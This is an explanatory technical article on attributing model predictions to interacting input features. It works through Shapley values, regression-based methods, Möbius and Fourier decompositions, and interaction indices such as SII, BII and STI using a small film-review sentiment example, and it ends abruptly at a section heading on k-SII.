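# Attributing model behavior to interacting parts of the input

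## Crediting a model's output to single inputs

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. If a sentiment classifier rates a film review as positive, an attribution method gives each word a score that is above zero if the word raised the rating and below zero if it lowered it. The same methods work on the patches of an image or the sentences of a long document. People use the scores to check what a model relies on. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores for one post showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

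Most attribution methods score each part of the input separately. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) reviews the most popular ones and notes that none considers the importance that two or more features share. The omission is odd for language, where "not good" is negative although "good" is not. To address this, interaction attribution scores groups of features as well as single ones. Much of it draws on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how players divide what they earn together. The single-score methods use the simplest form of the same theory.

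### A prediction as a cooperative game

In a cooperative game, any subset of the players can form a team, and a function v gives the amount each team would earn. We can turn a prediction into such a game by treating each part of the input as a player. These parts, usually called features, can be words, sentences or image patches, depending on how detailed the explanation should be. A mask specifies which features to keep and which to remove or replace with a neutral filler. The value function v(S) is the number the model produces when only the features in the set S are kept. With n features there are 2^n masks, including the one that keeps no features and the one that keeps them all.

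That definition leaves open what replaces a removed word and which number to read off the model. Both choices can change the scores considerably. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution. The number must also be the same each time it is computed for the same masked prompt. A chatbot that samples its answers can respond differently each time, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the theory's guarantees assume this does not happen. A common workaround is to keep the model's original answer fixed and measure its probability under each mask.

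The example sentence used below, "Her acting never fails to impress", comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions in long inputs. The numbers are invented. The features are the words "never" (N), "fails" (F) and "impress" (I), and the other words always stay in place. The value v is the log-odds of a positive rating, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative". It is zero when the classifier gives both ratings equal probability.

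| Words kept | v | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| never | −1 | 27% |
| fails | −2 | 12% |
| impress | 2 | 88% |
| never, fails | 1 | 73% |
| never, impress | −1 | 27% |
| fails, impress | −1 | 27% |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 95% |

The pattern is roughly what a reader of English would expect. "Never" and "fails" are negative on their own, and either one makes "impress" negative, but together they cancel out and the phrase is positive.

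### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each player its average marginal contribution, meaning the average change in v when that player joins. To divide the final 3 among the words, we treat each word as a player and average over the six orders in which the words can be added. "Never" comes first in two orders, and v then falls by 1. When it comes second, v rises by 3 (from −2 to 1) if it follows "fails" and falls by 3 (from 2 to −1) if it follows "impress". In the two orders where it comes last, v rises by 4 (from −1 to 3). The average is (−1 − 1 + 3 − 3 + 4 + 4) / 6 = 1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress".

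In general, the score φ(i) of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley's formula owes its standing to a theorem. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, on every game with v(∅) = 0:

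- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the full output minus the output with everything removed. Here 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get the same score.
- **Null player** (or dummy): a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

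The proof shows how the Shapley value treats joint effects. Suppose a game is worth 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get nothing, by the null-player axiom. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force an equal split. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, with weights called Möbius coefficients (which matter a great deal once groups get their own scores), so additivity determines the scores for all other games. The Shapley value therefore divides each joint effect equally among the members of its group. Sarpong and Commey give a simple example, a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, against a baseline of zero. Neither input changes the output alone, and each gets a score of one half.

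Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. If a model multiplies all its inputs together, and the inputs are independent and average zero, every input gets the same share of the output, even if one is far larger than the rest. They attribute this to the additivity axiom, which a game theory textbook they cite calls "not nearly so innocent" as the others. The axiom seems harmless when a model is a sum of separate effects, but there is less reason to accept it for other models. Without it, the Shapley formula can no longer be called the only fair one.

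People still use Shapley values despite these problems. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends them as a way to explain how language models read financial text, but names the amount of computation they require as a notable limitation. An exact calculation needs all 2^n values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so in practice people estimate Shapley values from a sample.

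### LIME, LASSO and the additive form

Other methods compute their scores by regression. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes random sets of words from a text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the presence or absence of each word. Versions of the text with fewer words removed count for more in the fit. The linear model's weights, limited to a handful of words, are the explanation.

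*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method to find which sentences of a supplied document led a language model to its answer. It draws masks uniformly at random and fits the weights with LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. One example with 98 sentences needs only 32 masks. The regression predicts log-odds instead of probabilities because a sum of weights can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

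These look like rather different procedures, but Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that they share one form. Each explanation is itself a small model of the larger one,

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φ(i) over the features i in S,

with a constant φ₀ and one number per feature. Lundberg and Lee called any method of this form additive feature attribution, and gave the name SHAP to the Shapley version of it. What separates the methods is how they choose the numbers.

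Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are also the solution to a regression. They are the best least-squares fit under a particular weighting of the masks, which puts infinite weight on the empty mask and the full one. In a game with three features, the other six masks get equal weight, so the scores 1, 0.5 and 1.5 are the best additive fit to the middle six rows of the table among fits that match the first and last rows exactly. If that requirement is dropped and all eight masks get equal weight, the best fit is 0.75, 0.25 and 1.25 with a constant of −1. These three scores are the Banzhaf values, an alternative to Shapley values that weights all sets of other players equally. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) explains their link with least squares.

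### What three numbers leave out

On its own, each word lowers the log-odds, "never" by 1 and "fails" by 2, yet both get positive credit. Kang and colleagues report the same for their original sentence, where methods that give each word one score attribute the positive sentiment to "never" and "fails".

These scores are not errors. Removing "never" from the full sentence lowers v from 3 to −1, so the word helps in that context. But its effect is −1, 3, −3 or 4 depending on which other words are present, and its score of 1 is an average of these effects. No other choice of three scores could capture this variation, because an additive explanation has to give "never" the same effect under every mask.

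The table below shows the additive explanations' predictions for each mask next to those of a fit that also has a weight for each pair of words.

| Words kept | v | Sum of Shapley scores | Best additive fit | Best fit with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.375 |
| never | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −1.375 |
| fails | −2 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −2.375 |
| impress | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.625 |
| never, fails | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.375 |
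| never, impress | −1 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.625 |
| fails, impress | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.625 |

A second classifier could output the numbers in the Shapley column. It would treat "never" as mildly positive and "fails" as slightly positive whatever words surround them, so it would not account for negation. Its Shapley values would also be 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so someone who sees only these scores could not tell the two classifiers apart. They can share scores because the Shapley calculation reduces seven free numbers to three. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) notes that n numbers completely determine an additive function, while a general one is "of exponential complexity".

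The standard measure of the loss is R², which researchers in this area call faithfulness. It is the share of the variation in v over random masks that an explanation reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average of v over all masks. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that predicts the average every time scores 0. For real inputs there are too many masks to try them all, so Kang and colleagues estimate R² from 10,000 random ones per input. With three words, eight masks cover everything.

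The best additive fit has an R² of about 0.21. The fit with pairs reaches about 0.95 and is never off by more than 0.375. Using the Shapley scores to predict v gives an R² of about −0.53, which is worse than guessing the average. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that the R² of SHAP scores can also fall below zero on real language models, so they compare their own method against LASSO instead. Shapley set out to divide one total among the players, not to predict what every smaller team would earn.

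The 0.95 is also somewhat suspect, because a fit with pairs has seven coefficients for eight values and would average about 0.86 on eight random draws from a bell curve. The additive fit would average about 0.43 on the same draws. The 0.21 is therefore more informative, although a sentence built around a double negative is close to the worst case.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues find that linear fits to the behavior of real models are "often quite faithful". In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences account for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their separate effects, so an additive explanation loses little.

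Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer, the design behind current language models, cannot represent a non-trivial additive function of its tokens. A transformer combines tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average, and the average of identical items is the same however many there are. An additive model should therefore rate "perfect perfect" higher than "perfect", but a transformer gives both the same output. Transformers trained on artificial data that followed an additive rule exactly still returned almost constant values as strings of "perfect" grew longer.

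The proof leaves out positional encodings, although the trained models had them. It also depends on comparing texts of different lengths. If a mask replaces each removed word with a filler, the length stays fixed, so an average is a sum divided by a constant and the obstacle disappears. The theorem therefore removes any reason to assume that additive scores will succeed on a given input, but it does not show that they must fail. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that a highly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input being explained. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits and showing the result to the user.

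If the fit is poor, the obvious remedy is to score groups of words, perhaps "never fails" and "fails to impress". Three words form only three pairs and one triple, but a hundred words form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, each of which could be given a score that has to be computed and read. What do group scores add to an explanation, and how much extra work do they require?

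## What it means for inputs to interact

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In "Her acting never fails to impress", adding "never" on its own lowers the log-odds of a positive rating by 1, but adding it when "fails" is already present raises them by 3. The difference, 4, is the interaction between "never" and "fails" when "impress" is missing.

### The discrete derivative

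For any two features i and j, and any set T of other features that stay in place, the interaction is

Δ({i, j}; T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

Mathematicians call this a discrete derivative, and T is its context. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so "never" and "fails" alter each other's effects by the same amount. The formula gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4, as before, when "impress" is absent, and 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 when it is present.

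The same two words therefore have two different interactions, and in a text with n features they would have 2^(n−2), one for each subset of the remaining words. These interactions can even differ in sign. For "never" and "impress", the discrete derivative is −2 without "fails" and 1 with it. When "fails" is absent, "never" removes the 2 points that "impress" would add, but when "fails" is present, "never" raises the contribution of "impress" from 1 to 2.

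*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that a positive interaction means each feature increases what the other contributes. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) compares positive interaction to taking a minimum, where the result is high only if both inputs are, and negative interaction to taking a maximum, where one high input is enough. This comparison comes from decision analysis, where a better score on a criterion normally helps. Words can also lower a rating, which makes the sign of an interaction harder to interpret.

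For larger groups, we repeat the subtraction. The interaction among three words is the interaction of two of them with the third present, minus the same interaction with the third absent. Here that is 7 − 4 = 3, and starting from "never" and "impress" gives the same answer, 1 − (−2) = 3. For any group S,

Δ(S; T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(T ∪ L)

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including the empty set and S itself. The number of features in S is the order of the interaction. A pair needs four values of v, a triple needs eight, and a group of ten needs 1,024.

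Statisticians had the basic idea long before machine learning. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, by Enouen and Liu, traces it to Ronald Fisher's work on crop experiments in 1925 and credits John Tukey with isolating non-additivity as its key property in 1949. Experiments were so expensive then that researchers often assumed all interactions among three or more variables were zero. In 1993 Murofushi and Soneda proposed scoring a pair by a weighted average of its discrete derivative over all contexts, and in 1997 Michel Grabisch extended the score to groups of any size. This became the Shapley interaction index (SII). The Banzhaf interaction index (BII) gives every context equal weight, so its value for "never" and "fails" is 5.5.

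### Building the output from AND terms

We can also measure an interaction in a single context instead of averaging over contexts. The Möbius coefficient m(S) is the discrete derivative of S when nothing else is present. In 1959, the economist John Harsanyi defined the same numbers in a different way, as "dividends". A group's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all its smaller subgroups. "Never fails" has a value of 1, and its two words have dividends of −1 and −2, so the dividend of the pair is 1 − (−1) − (−2) = 4.

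The coefficients in the example are −1 for "never", −2 for "fails", 2 for "impress", 4 for "never" with "fails", −2 for "never" with "impress", −1 for "fails" with "impress", and 3 for all three words. They sum to 3, the output for the full sentence. For a smaller set of words, we add only the coefficients of groups that lie entirely inside it:

v(T) = Σ m(S), over every group S contained in T.

"Fails to impress", for instance, gets −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, which matches the classifier. The formula is exact for every mask and every value function. Each coefficient multiplies one of the all-or-nothing games behind Shapley's theorem, called unanimity games. Such a game is worth 1 if every member of S is present and 0 otherwise, like a logical AND. The Shapley value of "never" is its own coefficient of −1 plus half of each pair's coefficient and a third of the triple's, so −1 + 2 − 1 + 1 gives the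 familiar score of 1.

The coefficients also account for the effect of context. The interaction of "never" and "fails" rises from 4 to 7 when "impress" appears because the triple's coefficient of 3 is then added. If all groups larger than a pair had coefficients of zero, each pair's interaction would be the same in every context.

One drawback is that a Möbius coefficient describes an input far from the original. In a 200-word review, the coefficient for a pair of words comes from texts that keep at most those two words, and a classifier may behave oddly on such fragments.

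### The same function in OR and XOR terms

The AND terms are one of several sets of building blocks that can express any value function exactly. Another set consists of OR terms, each worth 1 if at least one member of S is present. The OR coefficient of a group, like its Möbius coefficient, is a discrete derivative, but it is taken with every other feature present instead of absent, and its sign is reversed for groups of even size. It therefore describes small changes to the full text instead of small additions to an empty one.

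The third set consists of parity functions, which equal +1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in S and −1 if it keeps an odd number. For two features, this amounts to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. The weights are called Fourier coefficients. The coefficient F(S) is the average, over all 2^n masks, of v times the parity function of S.

| Group | AND (Möbius) | OR | XOR (Fourier) |
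|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| never | −1 | 4 | −0.375 |
| fails | −2 | 4 | −0.125 |
| impress | 2 | 2 | −0.625 |
| never, fails | 4 | −7 | 1.375 |
| never, impress | −2 | −1 | −0.125 |
| fails, impress | −1 | −2 | 0.125 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 3 | −0.375 |

Each column reproduces all eight outputs of the classifier. For example, when the mask keeps only "never", the OR column gives 4 − 7 − 1 + 3 = −1, the sum of the scores for all groups that contain the word. But nearly all the individual scores differ between the columns. "Never" scores 4 in the OR column and −1 in the other, while the pair "never fails" scores −7 in the OR column and 4 in the other. Both sets of scores are correct, but a group's score means little until we know which kind of term it multiplies.

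Fourier coefficients have a simple link to the Banzhaf interaction index:

BII(S) = (−2)^|S| F(S).

This follows from summing the discrete derivatives of S over all 2^(n−|S|) contexts, which counts every value of v exactly once, with a plus or minus sign. BII divides this total by the number of contexts, and F divides it by the number of masks, which is 2^|S| times larger. The minus sign is needed because a discrete derivative always counts the full group as positive, while the parity function counts it as negative if its size is odd. For "never" and "fails", 4 × 1.375 = 5.5, the average of 4 and 7.

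Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, derive this link and connect it to an older construction by Guillermo Owen. Owen's multilinear extension, from 1972, lets each feature be partly present. If we keep "never", "fails" and "impress" independently with probabilities p, q and r, the expected output is

−p − 2q + 2r + 4pq − 2pr − qr + 3pqr.

The coefficients of Owen's polynomial are the Möbius coefficients. Differentiating the polynomial with respect to p and then q gives 4 + 3r, which is 4 when "impress" is certainly absent (r = 0), 7 when it is certainly present (r = 1), and 5.5 on average. The average of this ordinary derivative is the Banzhaf interaction index.

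### Short in one form, long in another

People hope to explain an output with a few interactions, but the number of nonzero terms depends on the building blocks used. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* that an AND of d features needs 2^d Fourier coefficients. If an answer requires ten sentences to be present together, one AND term describes it completely, but the Fourier form has 1,024 terms, each with a weight of about 0.001 in size. Conversely, a parity function of ten features is a single Fourier term but becomes 1,024 AND terms, with weights as large as 1,024.

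OR has the same problem. If three sentences each contain the answer and any one of them is enough, a single OR term captures it. With only AND terms, each sentence gets +1, each pair gets −1 to correct for double counting, and the triple gets +1 because the pairs subtract too much. Ten such sentences require 1,023 AND terms, and a reader could easily conclude that the model was doing something complicated. This is a good reason to allow both AND and OR terms when reducing a network to a short list of interactions.

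Parity functions have the advantage of being orthogonal, meaning the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks. Each squared Fourier coefficient therefore measures how much of the variation in v belongs to its group alone. In the example, the pair "never" and "fails" accounts for 72% of the variation and the three single words together account for 21%, which is why the best additive fit had an R² of 0.21.

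AND terms overlap, so we cannot drop one and keep the rest unchanged. If we delete the triple from the Fourier column, the remaining terms are the best fit with pairs, whose R² was 0.95. If we delete it from the Möbius column, R² drops to 0.57. The predictions for seven of the eight masks remain perfect, but the prediction for the full sentence, the input we wanted to explain, falls from 3 to 0.

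Overlap also makes errors worse. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for finding Möbius coefficients failed in practice because it amplified noise, and they chose the Fourier form for language models. Two of them, Erginbas and Kang, went back to AND terms in a paper on reconstructing networks such as logic circuits, where each measurement is an exact count. The choice seems to depend on how noisy the measurements are and on the shape of the function. A language model's behavior may take many terms to write in either form.

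### Four things that are not interaction

Correlated features do not necessarily interact. Correlation is a property of the data, and a model can add two perfectly correlated inputs without making them interact. However, correlation can affect the measured interaction, depending on how we fill in missing inputs. Suppose a model adds the readings of two thermometers in the same room, which always agree. Readings are measured relative to the average, and both are 1 today. If we replace a missing reading with the average, 0, the output is 0 with both readings missing, 1 with either one missing, and 2 with both present, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If we instead replace a missing reading with our best guess given the other, the output is 2 with either one missing, and the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2.

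In the second case, the correlation enters through the value function. Enouen and Liu describe a long dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data. They mostly favor the data when features are correlated, because ignoring the correlation means testing the model on inputs unlike any it was trained on. That concern is reasonable, but an interaction found this way may reflect only a fact about the thermometers, not the model's arithmetic.

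Attention weights are also a poor measure of interaction. A weight is never negative, though an interaction can be, and it describes an intermediate step in a transformer, whereas an interaction compares final outputs. A token with a large weight may supply information that never affects the output, or that affects it only additively. Two words can also interact without attending to each other, if a third token attends to both. *Attention is not Explanation*, a 2019 critique, drew a reply titled *Attention is not not Explanation*, and Enouen and Liu say that doubts about using the weights this way persist.

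The total effect of a group also differs from its interaction. Adding "never fails" to an empty sentence raises v by 1, and adding it to "impress" also raises v by 1, from 2 to 3. The interactions in these two contexts are 4 and 7. They are larger than the total effect because each word lowers v when added alone, and the interaction is the total effect minus these negative individual effects. A pair can also have a large total effect and no interaction if its members contribute independently, which is nearly true of the two sentences about Antarctica that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined.

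Finally, a feature can interact strongly without being important by the usual measures. For example, a game might be worth 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. Each feature adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of zero, but their interaction is −2.

### Redundancy and suppression

Researchers often call an interaction synergy if features contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and redundancy if they contribute less. Butler and colleagues apply these terms to a classifier's training images. Near-duplicate images are redundant, while images from different classes can be synergistic if the classifier can learn where to draw a boundary only from their combination.

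The trouble is that duplication is only one way to achieve less together. Suppression, where one word cancels another, can produce the same score:

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B state the same fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B cancels a helpful A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The output needs both A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B cancels a harmful A | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

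The first two rows need to be handled differently. If two sentences state the same fact, we can delete either one without changing the answer, but if B cancels A, deleting B changes the output from 0 to 1. The last row is roughly what happens in "not bad", and it has the same score as two facts that a model has to combine. The sign of an interaction shows only whether the joint effect is above or below the sum of the separate effects.

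*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) gives a similar example for tables of numbers. One model outputs 1 if either of two inputs is above 0.5, and both are. Another outputs 1 only if both are above 0.5, and only the first is. When random draws between 0 and 1 replace the removed inputs, the pair's interaction is −0.25 in both models (1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 in the first and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 in the second). But in the first model each input makes the other unnecessary, while in the second model the second input switches off the first, which Oh calls gating.

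To separate such cases, Oh measures three effects for each feature. The standalone effect a is what the feature does when everything else is removed, the in-context effect b is what it does when everything else is present, and c is the effect of everything else without it. The interaction d is b − a. Leaving aside thresholds for effects too small to matter, the six labels are:

- **Inactive:** a and b are both negligible.
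- **Standalone:** a and b are about equal.
- **Reversed:** a and b have opposite signs.
- **Amplified:** b is larger than a in size.
- **Redundant:** b is smaller than a in size, and c has the same sign as a and is at least half the size of d.
- **Gated:** b is smaller than a in size, but the other features do not make up for the loss in this way.

For the first input, a is 0.25 and b is 0 in both of Oh's models, and only c differs. It is 0.25 in the OR model, where the other input produces the same result by itself, and −0.25 in the AND model, where the other input rules that result out.

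Oh tested the labels on models trained to imitate functions with known logic. The method identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. A rule based only on a feature's own score and the pair's interaction inevitably identified none of either, because those two numbers cannot distinguish the cases. More surprisingly, the new measurements were not essential, because the full set of ordinary Shapley interaction scores already contained the information, though no single pair's score did. When Oh applied similar rules to those scores, using the summed scores of all other features in place of c, overall accuracy was 88–91%, compared with 86–88% for the original method.

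The labels can still mislead when more than two features are involved. In the film review, "never" has a = −1 and b = 4, and "fails" has a = −2 and b = 4, so both are labeled "reversed", which seems right for a double negative. But "impress" adds 2 both on its own and in the full sentence, so it is labeled "standalone", as if the other words made no difference to it. It does interact with them, but the Möbius coefficients for those interactions are −2, −1 and 3, which sum to zero.

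## Six indices that score interactions

The interaction between "never" and "fails" is 4 when "impress" is absent and 7 when it is present. To give the pair a single score, we need a rule for combining these numbers. An interaction index is such a rule. It turns a value function into scores for groups of features, usually up to some maximum order. With a maximum order of 2, the film review gets six scores, one for each word and one for each pair. The triple gets no score, so we also have to decide what to do with its Möbius coefficient of 3.

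Six indices extend the Shapley value or the Banzhaf value from single features to groups. The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) average the discrete derivative over contexts, and their scores generally do not sum to the model's output. Scores from the Shapley–Taylor index (STI), k-SII and Faith-Shap do sum to the output. Faith-Banzhaf is the best polynomial fit to the model over all masks. On the film review, the six indices give the pairs nearly the same scores, but some give "never" a positive score and others a negative one.

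### Averages over contexts

For a group S, both SII and BII are sums over every set T of features outside S:

SII(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ(S; T)

BII(S) = Σ [ 1 / 2^(n − |S|) ] · Δ(S; T)

The bracket is the weight of each context. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens explain the weights in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* by imagining that S joins a randomly chosen context. For BII, every context is equally likely. For SII, we first draw the context's size, with all sizes equally likely, and then draw a context of that size.

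In a three-word text, each pair leaves only one other word, which is either present or absent. SII and BII both give each of these two contexts a weight of one half. "Never" and "fails" score (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 under both indices, "never" and "impress" score (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5, and "fails" and "impress" score (−1 + 2) / 2 = 0.5. The single words keep their Shapley values under SII and their Banzhaf values under BII.

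*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives both indices from axioms, as Shapley had done for single players. It starts with linearity, dummy and symmetry. Linearity requires that adding two value functions adds their scores, and that multiplying a value function by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. Every score is then a weighted sum of the 2^n values of v.

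A feature is a dummy if it adds the same amount to every set. It does not interact with anything, so the dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any group that combines it with other features. This restricts the weighted sum to discrete derivatives, which are zero for any such group. The symmetry axiom requires that relabeling the features only relabels the scores, so the weight of a context can depend only on the number of features in the group and in the context.

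Mathematicians call any index of this form a cardinal interaction index. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) note in *SHAP-IQ* that STI and Faith-Shap also have this form, although they knew of no simple formula for the weights in Faith-Shap's lower-order scores.

In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal study the cardinal indices whose weights are probabilities, so that each score is a weighted average. They call these indices cardinal-probabilistic and single them out with two further axioms. The dummy partnership axiom concerns a group whose members have no effect until all of them are present. If the complete group adds the same amount to every set, its score must equal that amount. An AND of two words that is worth 1 must therefore give the pair a score of 1, so the weights must sum to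 1. A monotonicity axiom rules out negative weights by requiring that a group's score not be negative if no group up to its size ever has a negative discrete derivative.

SII, BII, the Möbius coefficient, and the discrete derivative with every other feature present all belong to this family. The Möbius coefficient puts all its weight on the empty context. Fujimoto and colleagues also correct the history of SII by noting that Owen defined its version for pairs twenty years before Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it.

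### The recursive axiom and 2-efficiency

To determine the weights, Roubens and Grabisch added a recursive axiom. It says that a group's interaction equals the interaction of all but one of its members when the remaining member is always present, minus their interaction when that member is always absent. In the case of "never" and "fails", if "fails" is always present, adding "never" raises v by 3 without "impress" and by 4 with it, so the Shapley value of "never" is 3.5. If "fails" is always absent, adding "never" lowers v by 1 or 3, depending on whether "impress" is present, so its Shapley value is −2. The SII score of the pair is the difference between these two values, 5.5.

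The axiom determines the scores of pairs from those of single features, the scores of triples from those of pairs, and so on. It leaves only the scores of single features undetermined. If these satisfy efficiency and the other axioms, they must be the Shapley values, and the index is SII.

BII results from replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency, which requires that merging two features into one leaves their combined score unchanged. Suppose we always keep or remove "never fails" as a unit. The unit adds 1 to an empty sentence and 1 to "impress", so its Shapley value and its Banzhaf value are both 1. The Banzhaf values of the two separate words, 0.75 and 0.25, also sum to 1, but their Shapley values sum to 1.5. 2-efficiency is attractive if the division into features is arbitrary, for example when a language model splits a word into two tokens.

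The recursive axiom seems to have little purpose besides making the answer unique. Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made", and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) repeats the objection. Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with a consistency condition. If the members of a group have no effect until all of them are present, the group behaves like a single player, so its interaction score should equal the score it would get if we merged it into one player. With the axioms of their family, this condition leads to SII or BII, again depending on whether the single scores satisfy efficiency or 2-efficiency.

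### Why SII scores do not sum to the output

The efficiency axiom behind SII applies only to single features. The Shapley values of the three words already sum to the full output of 3, and the pair scores add 5.5, for a total of 8.5. BII's six scores sum to 7.75.

The Möbius coefficients reveal where the excess comes from. For both indices, the score of a group S is a weighted sum over every group T that contains S:

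SII(S) = Σ m(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

BII(S) = Σ m(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|)

SII counts the coefficient of "never fails", 4, twice, because the pair gets all of it and each of the two words gets half. It counts the triple's coefficient, 3, 2.5 times, because each of the three words gets a third of it and each of the three pairs gets half. The triple therefore adds 7.5 to the total instead of 3.

The amount of double counting depends on the model. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) consider a model that outputs 1 if all n features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has an SII score of 1/(n − 1), so the pairs alone sum to n/2. With 20 features, the pair scores sum to 10, while the model's output is 1.

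Their other example is a majority vote, which outputs 1 if at least half the features are present. Every pair has an SII score of zero, although no feature can change the result alone when there are more than two. With three features, two of them interact by 1 when the third is absent, because together they reach the majority, and by −1 when it is present, because either one is then enough. The SII score averages these two values to zero, which a reader could easily take to mean that the features do not interact.

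SII can still measure how strongly a group interacts, because an average does not have to sum to anything. But we cannot read its scores as shares of the output. For that we need interaction efficiency, the requirement that the scores of all groups up to the maximum order sum to the full output minus the output with everything removed.

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency together do not determine an index. For example, giving every word its Shapley value and every pair a score of zero satisfies all four axioms but gives no information about interactions. An efficient index therefore needs another principle to define it.

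### STI: larger effects go to the largest groups

Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an interaction distribution axiom. If a model is a single AND of the features in a set T, the axiom requires a score of zero for every smaller group within T that has fewer than k features, where k is the maximum order. So as long as pairs have their own scores, a single word never gets credit for an effect that requires two words.

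The proof that only one index satisfies all five axioms is short. By linearity, we need to consider only models that are a single AND of some set T. If T has fewer than k features, T itself gets the full score. If it has k or more, dummy removes every group with a member outside T, and interaction distribution removes every group smaller than k. Efficiency and symmetry then divide the output equally among the groups of k features inside T. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, we get

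STI(S) = m(S) if |S| < k

STI(S) = Σ m(T) / C(|T|, k), over every T that contains S, if |S| = k.

In the film review, the individual words keep their Möbius coefficients of −1, −2 and 2. The triple's coefficient of 3 is split equally among the three pairs, which adds 1 to each. "Never fails" therefore scores 5, "never" with "impress" scores −1, and "fails" with "impress" scores 0. All the scores sum to 3, as efficiency requires.

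STI is also an average over contexts for groups of size k:

STI(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ(S; T) / C(n − 1, |T|)

To obtain these weights, we put the features in a random order and measure the interaction of S in the context of the features that come before every member of S. "Impress" comes before both "never" and "fails" in a third of the orders, so the score is 4 × 2/3 + 7 × 1/3 = 5. SII uses a similar procedure but merges the pair into one item before ordering. "Impress" then comes before the pair in half the orders, so the score is 5.5.

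The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function from its derivatives at one point. If we keep every word with the same probability t, Owen's polynomial becomes −t + t² + 3t³. Its derivative at zero is −1, the sum of the STI scores of the single words. At t = 1 the polynomial equals the output of 3, so the remainder is 3 − (−1) = 4, the sum of the pair scores.

Tsai and colleagues object that the scores for single features measure only what each feature does alone, while the scores for the largest groups absorb effects they cannot represent well. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of order k mix interactions of several sizes. They point out that raising k reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer.

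### k-SII: subtracting what SII counts twice

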